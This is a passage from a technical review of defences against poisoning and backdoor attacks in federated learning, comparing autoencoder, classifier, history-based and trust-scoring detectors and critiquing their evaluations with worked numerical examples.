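The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal distribution. This makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples.

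In each round, the server samples coordinates from every update, reconstructs them with the autoencoder, and computes the mean reconstruction error over all clients. It discards the updates whose error is above the mean and averages the rest. Unlike Krum, the method does not need an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

Li and colleagues tested it with 100 clients per round, 20 to 50 of them malicious, on three datasets that covered image classification and sentiment analysis. They report F1 scores between 0.87 and 1.00. The F1 score counts both kinds of mistake:

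$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of malicious clients caught, $FP$ the number of honest clients flagged, and $FN$ the number of malicious clients missed. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, a score of 0.87 could mean that the detector caught all 30 and flagged nine honest clients, or that it missed seven attackers and flagged no honest clients. A detector that flags every client would score 0.67 when half of them are malicious.

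The resulting models were also more accurate than Krum's. Some of that advantage comes from averaging many clients' updates, which MultiKrum also does, so comparing against Krum alone doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed.

The detector also had favourable training data. Li and colleagues produced its honest examples by fitting models to the test portions of the datasets that supplied the clients' data, so the honest updates in the experiment resembled those the detector had trained on. A bank or hospital network would need a central dataset that represents its members equally well. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) object that it is hard to get enough honest updates to train an autoencoder.

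### What a threshold at the mean does

Unless all errors are equal, some are above their mean. The 2020 detector therefore discards honest clients whenever nobody attacks. Take ten honest clients with errors of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7, and add different attackers:

| Attackers added to the ten honest clients | Mean error | Honest clients flagged | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
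| None | 1.10 | 3 of 10 | none present |
| One, with error 5 | 1.45 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Four, each with error 5 | 2.21 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Three with error 5, one with error 100 | 9.00 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| Four, each with error 1.0 | 1.07 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 4 |

If honest errors spread symmetrically around their mean, the server loses half of its honest clients in a round without attackers. The F1 scores do not reflect this loss because they come from rounds in which 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Many attackers with large errors pull the mean well above the honest clients' errors, as in the third row. An honest client with unusual data will also tend to have a high error every round, so the model may never learn from it.

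Li and colleagues argued that the moving threshold protects against adaptive attackers because the server computes it only after all the updates have arrived, so nobody can aim just below it in advance. They did not test this with an attacker who knew the method. In the fourth row, colluding attackers get around the threshold by sacrificing one client, whose enormous error lifts the mean above the errors of the other three. In the fifth row, the attackers don't need to know the threshold. Their updates only have to look about as normal as the average honest client's, which anyone with a copy of the autoencoder can check before sending.

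Other researchers have found the detector much weaker, even against standard attacks. *FLDetector* (2022) compares the variational autoencoder with its own method, which checks each client's consistency over time. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, the autoencoder missed 99% of the malicious clients under both an untargeted attack and a backdoor attack with enlarged updates, even though the experimenters had let it train on all the clients' data. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing method carefully, but the gap between an F1 score of at least 0.87 and a miss rate of 99% is too large to ignore. At the least, the original scores do not carry over to other attacks and settings.

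### What later autoencoders changed

Later designs kept the reconstruction error and changed the threshold, the input or the response to a high score. *FedNIA* (2025) sets the threshold from both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clients' errors, and cites Cantelli's inequality in support:

$$P(\text{Err} \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

When $k=0$, the threshold is the plain mean, and the inequality gives no useful limit on how many clients can exceed it. Raising $k$ to 2 limits that number to a fifth of the clients. In the example above, this would reduce the false alarms in a quiet round from three to one.

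The same limit can also let attackers through. When four of the 14 clients are malicious with an error of 5 each, the threshold at $k=2$ is 5.76, and all four pass. They would still pass with errors of 5,000, because they make up more than a fifth of the clients and the standard deviation rises with their errors. Without an estimate of the number of attackers, no single value of $k$ suits both a round with few or no attackers and a round with many. *FedNIA* notes that a score above the threshold does not prove malice.

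*FedNIA* also feeds its autoencoder activations, the values inside a client's model as it processes an input, instead of the model's parameters. *FL-CLEANER* also uses activations, but its autoencoder is a conditional variational one, which receives extra information alongside the data and can adjust what it treats as normal. *FL-CLEANER* is designed for heterogeneous clients and clusters the autoencoder's errors. FedCVAE, described in *FedUP* (2025), also filters updates by the errors of a conditional autoencoder. Researchers have applied autoencoders to graphs of updates from language models as well. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey from September 2026, still counts autoencoders among the strong defences against malicious updates.

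A less common response is to repair suspicious updates. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that an honest update with slight noise added is very hard to distinguish from the original. The defense first removes the clients that other tests catch. It then splits the remaining updates into two groups by reconstruction error and replaces those in the high-error group with their reconstructions. The split always produces a high-error group, even when every client is honest. An honest client in that group loses only what made its update unusual, though this may be the part worth learning when clients' data are heterogeneous.

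Some detectors don't need a trusted central collection of updates. *GShield* (2025) learns the distribution of honest updates during federated training, by clustering clients on the angles between their updates and fitting a Gaussian distribution to the similarity scores. The server therefore needs no clean data, but the method relies on the cluster it learns from being honest. In *FIDELIS* (2025), the clients train the detectors themselves on a public dataset. Each client computes nine statistics of the gradients in every batch, such as the mean, the skew and the length, and summarises each statistic over the batches with five numbers. The resulting 45 numbers go to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual point is separated from the rest after few splits, which marks it as an anomaly.

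### A classifier trained on simulated attacks

Quan and colleagues based their method on the observation that defenders can also learn from published attacks. The server holds 5% of the training data, which no client uses. It trains some models honestly on this data and others on copies in which it has planted a backdoor trigger and changed the labels. It then trains the detector, a small fully connected network, on both sets of models, each marked as honest or backdoored. Once federated training starts, the server averages only the updates that the detector classifies as honest.

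The shared model was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. The researchers gave the detector the weights of only one convolutional layer, which they picked at random.

They divided three image datasets among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and trained for 100 rounds. The attackers multiplied their updates by factors of 10 to 100. The main measure of detection was the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random malicious update as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the detector ranks every malicious update above every honest one.

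| Dataset | AUC | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 10–12% | 91% |
| MNIST | 0.96–0.97 | 10–12% | 96% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.96–0.98 | 10–12% | 93–94% |

With ten classes, a success rate of 10% is what guessing would give, so the backdoor had practically no effect.

Quan and colleagues also compared their detector with six other defences on CIFAR-10, including Krum, the median and the autoencoder that Li and colleagues published in 2020. To constrain the attackers, the server rejected any update with a length above 20, a limit that most honest updates fell below. Once attackers made up more than 30% of the clients, the classifier still stopped the backdoor, but none of the other six defences did. One reason is that the classifier classifies each update separately, using a boundary fixed in training, whereas a threshold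 set at the round's mean shifts when many clients are malicious. *FedUP* notes that detectors that rely on an honest majority become ineffective without one.

### Attacks that were absent from training

A classifier may face attacks that were not in its training set. The results in the table partly address this problem, because the server trained the detector on images with a small watermark, while the attackers replaced the corners of their images. On MNIST, Quan and colleagues tried every combination of three triggers. The third, "blended", mixes a faint pattern into the picture.

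| Trigger the attackers used | AUC of the watermark-trained detector | AUC of the corner-trained detector | AUC of the blended-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Corner | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Blended | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Each detector's score fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on a trigger it had not trained on, so the detectors have evidently learned something the three backdoors share.

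But the three attacks are alike in almost every other way. Each attacker poisoned all of its local data, trained normally, and scaled up the resulting update. An "unseen" attack here uses a new picture with the same method. The experiments include no untargeted attack and no attack that poisons only a small part of the attacker's data, so they do not show that the detector would recognise a new kind of attack.

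An earlier defence trained on simulated attacks shows where even this milder kind of generalisation can fail. *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021) trained a network to compare each update with a robust estimate of the honest mean, starting from the median, and to give dissimilar updates less weight. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and the same trigger used in training, the backdoor succeeded on 6% to 7% of triggered images with one to three attackers and on 13% with four, compared with 57% to 91% under plain averaging.

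They then moved the trigger to other parts of the image and changed the gaps between its bars. The defence held with one or two attackers but not with three or four. Wan and Chen explain that a trigger in the top-right corner leaves a different trace in the update from one in the top-left. A single client with this trace stands out, but if four in ten have it, they might simply be clients whose photographs often have an object in that corner. Quan and colleagues' classifier should be less affected because it does not compare clients with one another, but for the same reason it cannot detect that several clients have made the same strange change.

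Wan and Chen suggest distributing retrained detectors like security patches, and Quan and colleagues propose adding each new attack to the training set. This works for attacks that have already been discovered. But a backdoor does its damage unnoticed, so the retrained detector may arrive long after the attack.

### An attacker who trains a copy

Quan and colleagues tested one adaptive attacker, which trained its own detector on its own data and added a penalty to its training loss whenever that detector recognised the update as malicious. The server responded by training on slightly altered updates and combining several detectors with random parameters, so that the attacker could not compute exactly how the server would judge an update. After 100 rounds, the AUC was 0.964 on CIFAR-10, 0.921 on SVHN and 0.941 on MNIST, compared with 0.990, 0.980 and 0.955 without adaptation.

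The AUC does not measure how many honest clients the server would discard. Quan and colleagues say that most poisoned updates are still detectable on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 20%. At that rate, the server would discard 16 of 80 honest clients in every round.

The attacker was also weaker than it could have been. It multiplied its updates by 100, which made them conspicuous, and it practised against a copy of the detector rather than the server's own. The researchers leave a stronger attacker, one that aims only to defeat the detector, to future work.

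### What each design misses

An autoencoder in effect flags updates that are improbable among honest ones, whereas a classifier flags updates that are more probable among known attacks than among honest updates. These criteria can give very different results. Suppose each update is a single number. Honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the known attack produces values close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The autoencoder flags anything more than 2 away from zero. The classifier flags any value that is more probable under the known attack than among honest updates.

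| Update | Detector fitted to honest updates | Classifier fitted to honest updates and the known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack, at 1.0 | Passes | Flags |
| New subtle attack, at −1.0 | Passes | Passes |
| New crude attack, at 6.0 | Flags | Passes |
| Unusual honest client, at 2.3 | Flags | Passes |

The classifier catches an attack whose values fall within the honest range, because it was trained on examples of that attack. However, it also flags 11% of honest clients, those that happen to send values near 1, while the other detector flags about 5%. It accepts the value 6.0, which no honest client would plausibly send, because 6.0 resembles the known attack even less than honest values do. A neural network may not follow these probabilities so far from its training data, so it could either accept or reject 6.0. Quan and colleagues' limit on the length of updates covers this gap for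 very large updates.

Both detectors miss the subtle new attack at −1.0 because it looks like an honest update and resembles nothing in the attack collection. Combining the two detectors would not catch it either.

### An auditor trained on public data

Raza and colleagues need neither simulated attacks nor a large collection of honest updates. Their server trains one reference model on a public dataset and records, for each example, the input, the activations of the last convolutional layer and an output probability. They use these records to train an "auditor", a one-class support vector machine that draws a boundary around the normal records. One model yields thousands of records, so a single honest training run is enough.

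To check a client, the server loads the client's parameters into the reference model and runs it on held-out public data. The auditor labels each resulting record normal or abnormal. If $h_i$ is the percentage of abnormal records for client $i$, the server accepts the update when

$$h_i \le h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}\rvert$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the reference model's own percentages on its training data and on the held-out data, and the researchers set $\alpha=1$. This threshold does not depend on the other clients, so attackers cannot move it as they can a mean.

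Raza and colleagues tested the auditor on heart recordings and on motion-sensor data for recognising activities such as walking or typing. On the heart data, with a threshold of 25%, honest clients scored between 9.7% and 22.1%, and the attacker between 47.7% and 100%. The attacker's lowest score came from an attack that swapped the labels of only two classes. On the activity data, with a threshold of 30%, honest clients scored below 24% and the attacker at least 81%.

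These margins are wide, but the experiments used only three clients, one of them malicious. The attacks were also crude, such as setting every parameter to the same large number. The researchers acknowledge that none of the tested attacks used knowledge of the auditor, although the threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of it. They also acknowledge that the threshold lets through small amounts of poison, which could add up across many colluding clients. With an honest client at 10%, there is room for another 15 percentage points of abnormal behaviour before the server reacts. They did not test backdoors with a trigger, which might not produce abnormal activations at all on public data that lacks the trigger.

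The public data must represent every class in the task, so Raza and colleagues rule out applications such as rare diseases or new viruses, where unfamiliar classes keep appearing. Some other servers synthesise the data they need, but synthetic examples must also resemble the clients' data.

### Honest updates change during training

Gradients shrink during training while the noise may not, so late honest updates look different from early ones. A detector trained in advance may therefore start to reject honest updates, or accept attacks that resemble honest updates from earlier rounds.

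Quan and colleagues found little decay in detection over 100 rounds. Without an adaptive attacker, the AUC fell between rounds 10 and 100 from 0.995 to 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.974 to 0.955 on MNIST, but rose from 0.957 to 0.980 on SVHN. On MNIST, the share of pairs of malicious and benign updates that the detector ranked wrongly still rose from 2.6% to 4.5%, and the decay could be larger in systems that train for thousands of rounds.

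*FLAD* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) retrains its detector in every round. The server trains the current shared model on a small clean dataset, 300 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, to produce examples of honest updates. For each of a few chosen layers, it then trains a network that reduces the layer's weights to a single number, with a target of 1 for every honest example. The server runs the clients' updates through the same networks, and DBSCAN, a clustering method, groups clients whose numbers are close together, using a radius based on the spread of the server's own examples. The server keeps the group that best matches its examples and rejects all other clients.

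Tang and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks from the training data. They argue, against Wan and Chen in particular, that nobody can simulate every possible attack. But a network trained only on honest examples could satisfy the target perfectly by outputting 1 for every input, including malicious ones. The objective doesn't prevent this, so the method depends on the network not reaching that solution in its ten passes over the data.

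In experiments on MNIST with 20% of clients malicious, FLAD missed no attackers and flagged 0.8% of honest clients, averaged over six attacks. FLDetector also missed none but flagged 5.0% of honest clients. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, FLAD's average accuracy over eight attacks and one run without an attack was 64.1%, slightly above FLDetector's 63.5% and far above Krum's 35.4%. Plain averaging reached 64.8% when nobody attacked.

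The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using MNIST and strongly heterogeneous clients. Clustering the raw weights without the networks classified an average of 33% of clients correctly. Using the networks without clustering, so that the server accepted any value within the range of its own examples, raised the average to 69%. The full system classified all clients correctly. The server's clean data alone therefore did not cover the variety of honest clients, and the detector also needed the updates it was judging to learn how honest clients behave.

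Retraining took the server 0.69 seconds per round on MNIST and 1.65 seconds on CIFAR-10, and the server can retrain while the clients train. Accuracy changed little with a smaller dataset of 100 images or with one heavily biased towards a single class. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned server data harmed the defence.

They report that an adaptive attack had almost no effect even with 70% of clients malicious. The attack starts with an honest update plus noise and changes it step by step until the detector flags it, then sends the last version that passed. But each step makes the detector's numbers differ more from the honest ones. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would instead keep those numbers steady while moving the weights in a harmful direction.

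These detectors leave an attacker plenty of room to hide changes. In the MNIST model, FLAD reduces 8,450 weights to three numbers. For small changes, at least 8,447 independent directions leave all three numbers the same. On CIFAR-10, the detector uses only three layers of ResNet-18, so an attacker could leave those untouched and alter the others. The classifier of Quan and colleagues uses a single layer, which an attacker could avoid in the same way. Random sampling of coordinates, as in the 2020 autoencoder, makes it harder to know where to hide changes but does not remove the problem. If an attack changes 100 of a million parameters and the detector samples 3,000, there is a 74% chance that the sample includes none of the changed parameters.

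## Detectors that predict a client's update from its history

Krum, the median and most detectors trained in advance treat an update the same way regardless of who sent it. A server that records what each client sent earlier can check whether the latest update follows from the previous ones. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that if the server ignores this record, attackers can hide a small shift within the noise of honest updates and repeat it every round, causing an error that more training does not remove.

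### Why a rule without memory fails

The proof covers every permutation-invariant algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same if clients swap updates with one another in any round. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all belong to this class. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of the $n$ clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss $f$, which is lowest at $x^*$. For any such algorithm, there is a training problem on which the model $x_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

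$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^*) \ge c\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive constant. The bound does not shrink as $t$ grows, and it holds even when all clients draw on the same data distribution. It does require enough malicious clients, namely $\delta n \ge 4(1+\ln t)$. Twenty attackers among 100 clients meet this condition for 54 rounds, and 40 among 200 meet it for about 8,100.

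The proof compares two situations that the server may be unable to tell apart. Take 100 clients, a model with a single parameter $x$, and $\sigma=\mu=1$. In the first situation, every client is honest. Each client's gradient is usually $x$, but with a probability of 1 in 30 it is $x-5.48$. These rare values are genuine and put the best model at $x=0.18$. In the second situation, honest clients always send $x$, so the best model is at $x=0$. Twenty malicious clients take turns sending $x-5.48$, as often as it would appear by chance in the first situation. With a probability of at least one half, the server receives the same collection of numbers in every round of both situations, so any model it produces is wrong in at least one of them.

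The two situations differ in who sends the rare value. Over 54 rounds, every client in the first situation sends it about twice. In the second, each of the 20 attackers sends it about nine times and the other 80 clients never do. Keeping records by client lets a server detect this difference. A learned detector that ignores the sender can tell the two situations apart only if its training data show whether honest clients ever send $x-5.48$.

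The argument for using history assumes that the same clients are malicious in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the malicious clients can change from round to round, the bound applies to every algorithm, including those with memory.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) proposes local momentum, which uses clients' history without identifying them. Each client sends $m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$ instead of its latest gradient $g_t$. With $\beta=0.9$, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.23, while an attacker's constant shift of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and so is easier to notice. The paper combines momentum with centred clipping, which uses the previous round's aggregate as its starting guess. However, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned two standard attacks to get past centred clipping.

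### How FLDetector predicts an update

FLDetector uses the record to name the malicious clients. It rests on the idea that an honest client's gradient changes only as much as the movement of the shared model explains. Khan and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The server predicts client $k$'s update from its previous one and the latest change in the shared model:

$$\hat g_t^{\,k} = g_{t-1}^{\,k} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

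Here $\hat H_t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. The server uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the Hessian from recent changes in the model and in the updates, without building the whole matrix.

2. It measures the prediction error $d_t^{\,k} = \lVert \hat g_t^{\,k} - g_t^{\,k}\rVert$.

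3. It averages the normalised errors $\tilde d_r^{\,k}$ over the last $N$ rounds to get a suspicion score:

$$s_t^{\,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=t-N+1}^{t} \tilde d_r^{\,k}$$

4. It clusters the scores. The gap statistic estimates how many clusters there are, and k-means assigns each client to one. The server treats the cluster with the higher average score as malicious, removes those clients and restarts training.

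Suppose the model's single parameter has just moved from 2.0 to 1.9, and the estimated curvature is 3. A client that last sent a gradient of 0.6 should now send $0.6 + 3\times(-0.1) = 0.3$. If it sends −0.5, the error is 0.8. But an honest client that also last sent 0.6, and whose own data give a curvature of 5, will send 0.1, an error of 0.2.

FLDetector uses one curvature estimate for all clients. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason why FLDetector struggles with heterogeneous data. FLDetector also misses data poisoning, because training on wrongly labelled pictures produces gradients that are as predictable as those from correctly labelled ones.

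Unlike a threshold at the mean, clustering lets the server keep every client when the scores form a single group. It may still fail when several attacks happen at once, because crude attackers can form the suspicious cluster on their own while subtle ones join the honest clients. Dou and colleagues found existing detectors especially unreliable when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together, and criticise them for often flagging honest clients.

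### FLDetector under harder tests

Khan and colleagues re-tested FLDetector as part of a wider critique of how researchers evaluate defences. They first made the task harder by slightly altering the images or labels. FLDetector still classified every client correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. On FEMNIST, where each client is a different writer, it flagged no clients at all.

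Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to varied handwriting, which spreads the honest updates further apart. Jia and colleagues, who built FLForensics, found that FLDetector could not identify malicious clients accurately in many of their experiments, and also blame heterogeneous data.

Attackers who behave consistently from round to round have defeated FLDetector. Khan and colleagues designed such an attack with knowledge of the method and of the honest updates. They tried it on four datasets with 5% to 20% of clients malicious. In half of the runs, each client sent a single gradient per round, and in the other half it trained locally first, as in federated averaging. With 20% malicious, the results were:

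| Dataset | Honest clients flagged, single gradient | Attackers missed, single gradient | Honest clients flagged, local training | Attackers missed, local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of the 32 combinations of dataset, training method and malicious share, and caught every attacker in only two. In some cases the server would have been better off without it. In the first row with single gradients, for example, it removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%.

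### How FLANDERS forecasts all clients together

FLANDERS, the detector that Gabrielli and colleagues developed, replaces the separate predictions with one forecast for all clients. The server writes each client's model as a column of numbers and places the columns side by side in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one row per parameter and one column per client. It then forecasts the next matrix from the last one:

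$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix $A$ describes how parameters influence one another, and $B$ does the same for clients. The server fits them to recent rounds by solving for $A$ with $B$ fixed, then for $B$ with $A$ fixed, and repeating this up to 100 times. Each client's anomaly score is the squared distance between the model it sent and its column in the forecast. The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and passes their models to any aggregation rule, such as the plain mean or Krum.

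Before refitting, the server replaces each rejected column with the same client's earlier model or with the current shared model. Otherwise, a client that sent nearly the same poisoned model twice would look predictable the second time. The replacement also lets a rejected client rejoin once it behaves honestly, whereas FLDetector removes such clients from training.

For a model with a million parameters, $A$ would have a trillion entries, so the server forecasts only a random sample of 500 parameters. With 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ then have 260,000 entries in total. In the main experiments, the server fitted them to two transitions between rounds, which contain only 100,000 numbers. Many choices of $A$ and $B$ therefore fit these transitions equally well, and the forecast depends partly on which one the fitting procedure returns.

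The method assumes that honest training is more predictable than an attack. To check this, Gabrielli and colleagues followed one honest and one malicious client through 50 rounds on MNIST and measured how much information each client's model carried about its next one. The honest client was more predictable under all four attacks tested. But two clients are weak evidence for a general rule, and one of the attacks adds random noise, which is unpredictable by definition.

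### Results with each aggregation rule

The main experiments had 100 clients with heterogeneous data, and every client took part in each of the 50 rounds. The attacks were untargeted. They included random noise, "A Little Is Enough", which makes shifts small enough to hide within the normal variation among honest updates, and two attacks that search for the most damaging update. Gabrielli and colleagues drew a new random set of malicious clients in every round, reasoning that an attacker can compromise an honest client at any time.

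With 20% of clients malicious, FLANDERS identified exactly the malicious clients in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. With 60% or 80% malicious, it did so in all 16. The three failures all involved OPT, one of the two search-based attacks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLANDERS caught 13% of the OPT attackers, fewer than the 20% that a random choice would catch.

FLDetector did no better than chance at any share of malicious clients. But it averages its scores over many rounds (20 in these experiments), and the attackers changed every round, so this comparison tests it in a situation it was not designed for.

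Gabrielli and colleagues present FLANDERS as a filter that doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. But in their experiments they set $k$ to the exact number of honest clients and gave FLDetector the same information. The filter therefore only had to rank the clients correctly, whereas a real server would also have to decide how many of the top-ranked clients to keep.

In the experiments, FLANDERS filtered the updates before each of six aggregation rules combined them. One of these rules, DnC, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates that lie furthest along it. The table gives the accuracy under the worst of the four attacks, first without FLANDERS and then with it.

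| Rule | MNIST, 20% malicious | MNIST, 80% malicious | CIFAR-10, 20% malicious | CIFAR-10, 80% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 12% → 62% | 11% → 75% | 10% → 28% | 10% → 32% |
| Median | 57% → 58% | 13% → 81% | 21% → 17% | 10% → 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 48% → 75% | 13% → 81% | 23% → 22% | 10% → 29% |
| MultiKrum | 73% → 77% | 12% → 87% | 27% → 35% | 10% → 38% |
| Bulyan | 81% → 83% | not applicable → 82% | 34% → 36% | not applicable → 40% |
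| DnC | 14% → 65% | 11% → 85% | 10% → 34% | 10% → 39% |

Bulyan cannot run on its own with 80% of clients malicious because it needs a large honest majority. With the filter applied first, every rule came close to the accuracy of the plain mean without attackers, which was 86% on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10. These baselines are low because the models were far from fully trained. Each figure is the best accuracy at any point in the run.

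Runs without attackers show roughly how much the results vary by chance. In these runs, the stated setting keeps all 100 clients, so adding the filter should not affect accuracy. Yet accuracy changed by −6 to +10 percentage points, depending on the rule and the dataset. The large gains in the table are well outside that range, but the small differences for Bulyan and the median with 20% malicious clients may be noise.

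The choice of aggregation rule matters much less when the filter removes every attacker than when the filter fails and the rule alone has to protect the model. Under OPT on MNIST with 20% malicious clients, the filter made practically no difference. With it, accuracy was 62% for the plain mean and 58% for the median, but 85% for MultiKrum and 84% for Bulyan. Without it, accuracy was 63%, 61%, 83% and 85%, respectively.

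### Detection without an honest majority

If 80 of 100 clients are malicious, comparing clients with one another favours the attackers. FLANDERS can still work because it compares each client's update with a forecast from past rounds, in which the server has replaced the models it rejected. It assumes that honest clients are predictable instead of assuming that most clients are honest. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend a robust rule such as Krum for the first round, when there is no history to forecast from. But Krum requires an honest majority, so a server facing 80% attackers from the beginning has no sound way to build that history.

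The attacks also became easier to detect as the number of attackers grew. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that OPT moves its updates further from the honest ones when many clients are malicious, because their number should be enough to get the updates past the aggregation rule. This is why FLANDERS caught every OPT attacker when 80% of clients were malicious, but few when 20% were. A harder test would be a malicious majority whose updates stay close to the honest ones.

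The margin can be small even when the ranking is right. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, a later version of the same work, compared the average scores of honest and malicious clients in a system of ten clients, three of them malicious. On MNIST the scores were:

| Attack | Honest clients | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.20 | 211.22 |
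| A Little Is Enough | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| OPT | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Min-Max, the other search-based attack | 1.12 | 1.51 |

No fixed threshold separates these averages. A threshold of 1.0 would reject the typical honest client under three of the attacks and accept the typical attacker under OPT. On CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, the OPT averages were 1.18 and 1.19. Detection therefore depended heavily on the exact number of attackers, which the experiments supplied.

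Karimireddy and colleagues' bound also applies here. Because the attackers changed every round, no algorithm can rule out a lasting error from small enough shifts. The perfect detection rates apply to attacks that moved their updates far enough from the forecast to stand out.

### An attacker who can compute the forecast

Gabrielli and colleagues also tested attackers who run the same forecasting model and send its output in place of honestly trained parameters. The attack does damage because forecast parameters perform worse than trained ones. In one version, the attackers guess that the server samples parameters from the model's last layer. In the other, they know which parameters it samples. The system had 20 clients, five of them malicious.

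| Rule | MNIST, sample guessed | MNIST, sample known | CIFAR-10, sample guessed | CIFAR-10, sample known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 84% | 78% | 45% | 25% |
| Plain mean with FLANDERS | 82% | 65% | 43% | 10% |
| MultiKrum | 87% | 86% | 41% | 23% |
| MultiKrum with FLANDERS | 90% | 73% | 47% | 10% |

When the attackers knew the sample, the filter made both rules worse. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The attackers' models matched the forecast better than honest ones did, so the filter kept them and rejected honest clients. If all five clients it removes are honest, the malicious share rises from 25% to 33%.

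Gabrielli and colleagues consider an attacker with this knowledge unrealistic. The defence therefore depends on keeping the sample secret. The later version of the work uses the same sample throughout training, so a single leak would expose it for all remaining rounds. A server could draw a new sample each round, but it would have to store the clients' complete models from recent rounds.

The later version also reports that detection remained perfect when only 100 parameters were sampled and 80% of clients were malicious. The tested attacks alter parameters throughout the model, so almost any sample reveals them. As with the 2020 autoencoder, the sample could miss an attack confined to a few parameters. Gabrielli and colleagues did not test backdoors, which need not alter the whole model.

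### Why clients need stable identities

A history is useful only if the server can tell which updates came from the same client and if clients return often enough to build one. Hospitals or banks that train together in every round meet both conditions, but phones generally don't. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector incompatible with phone-scale systems for this reason, so they did not test it there.

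The records would be sparse in one of their own experiments, which used other defences. They trained a language model on data from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds. If the server picks users at random, about 80% never take part, and only about 2% take part more than once.

When a client has no recent record, FLANDERS instead measures the distance between the client's model and the current shared model. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it a heuristic similar to Krum, so it loses the advantage of using history. They tested partial participation with ten clients, two of them malicious, under the Min-Max attack on MNIST. Accuracy was 92% when all ten took part in each round, 83% with five and 75% with two. They give no results without the filter, so the drop may come partly from training on fewer clients.

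Storage is a smaller obstacle, because FLDetector and FLANDERS need only recent rounds. FedRecover needs the complete history, and for that Khan and colleagues stored every client's update from a long MNIST training run, which took about 200 gigabytes.

An attacker who can open new accounts freely could also abandon a client when its suspicion score rises and return under another name with no record. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. Registration is easy for a group of hospitals but much harder for an app that anyone can install.

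## Detectors that test client models on the server's data

A server with its own labelled examples can test a client as soon as it appears, whereas a detector that relies on history has no data on a new client. The server can compare the client's update with one it computes from those examples, or run the client's model on them and measure how well it performs.

### FLTrust compares directions

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a "root dataset" of 100 clean, labelled examples. They argue that most operators can afford this, since Google already has employees type on Gboard to produce such data. In each round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset, as a client would, and gets its own update $g_0$. It then gives client $i$'s update $g_i$ a trust score:

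$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

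$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0):

| Client | Update sent | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, data like the server's | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Attacker, reversed and enlarged | (−50, 0) | 0 | ignored |
| Attacker, partly in agreement | (30, 40) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
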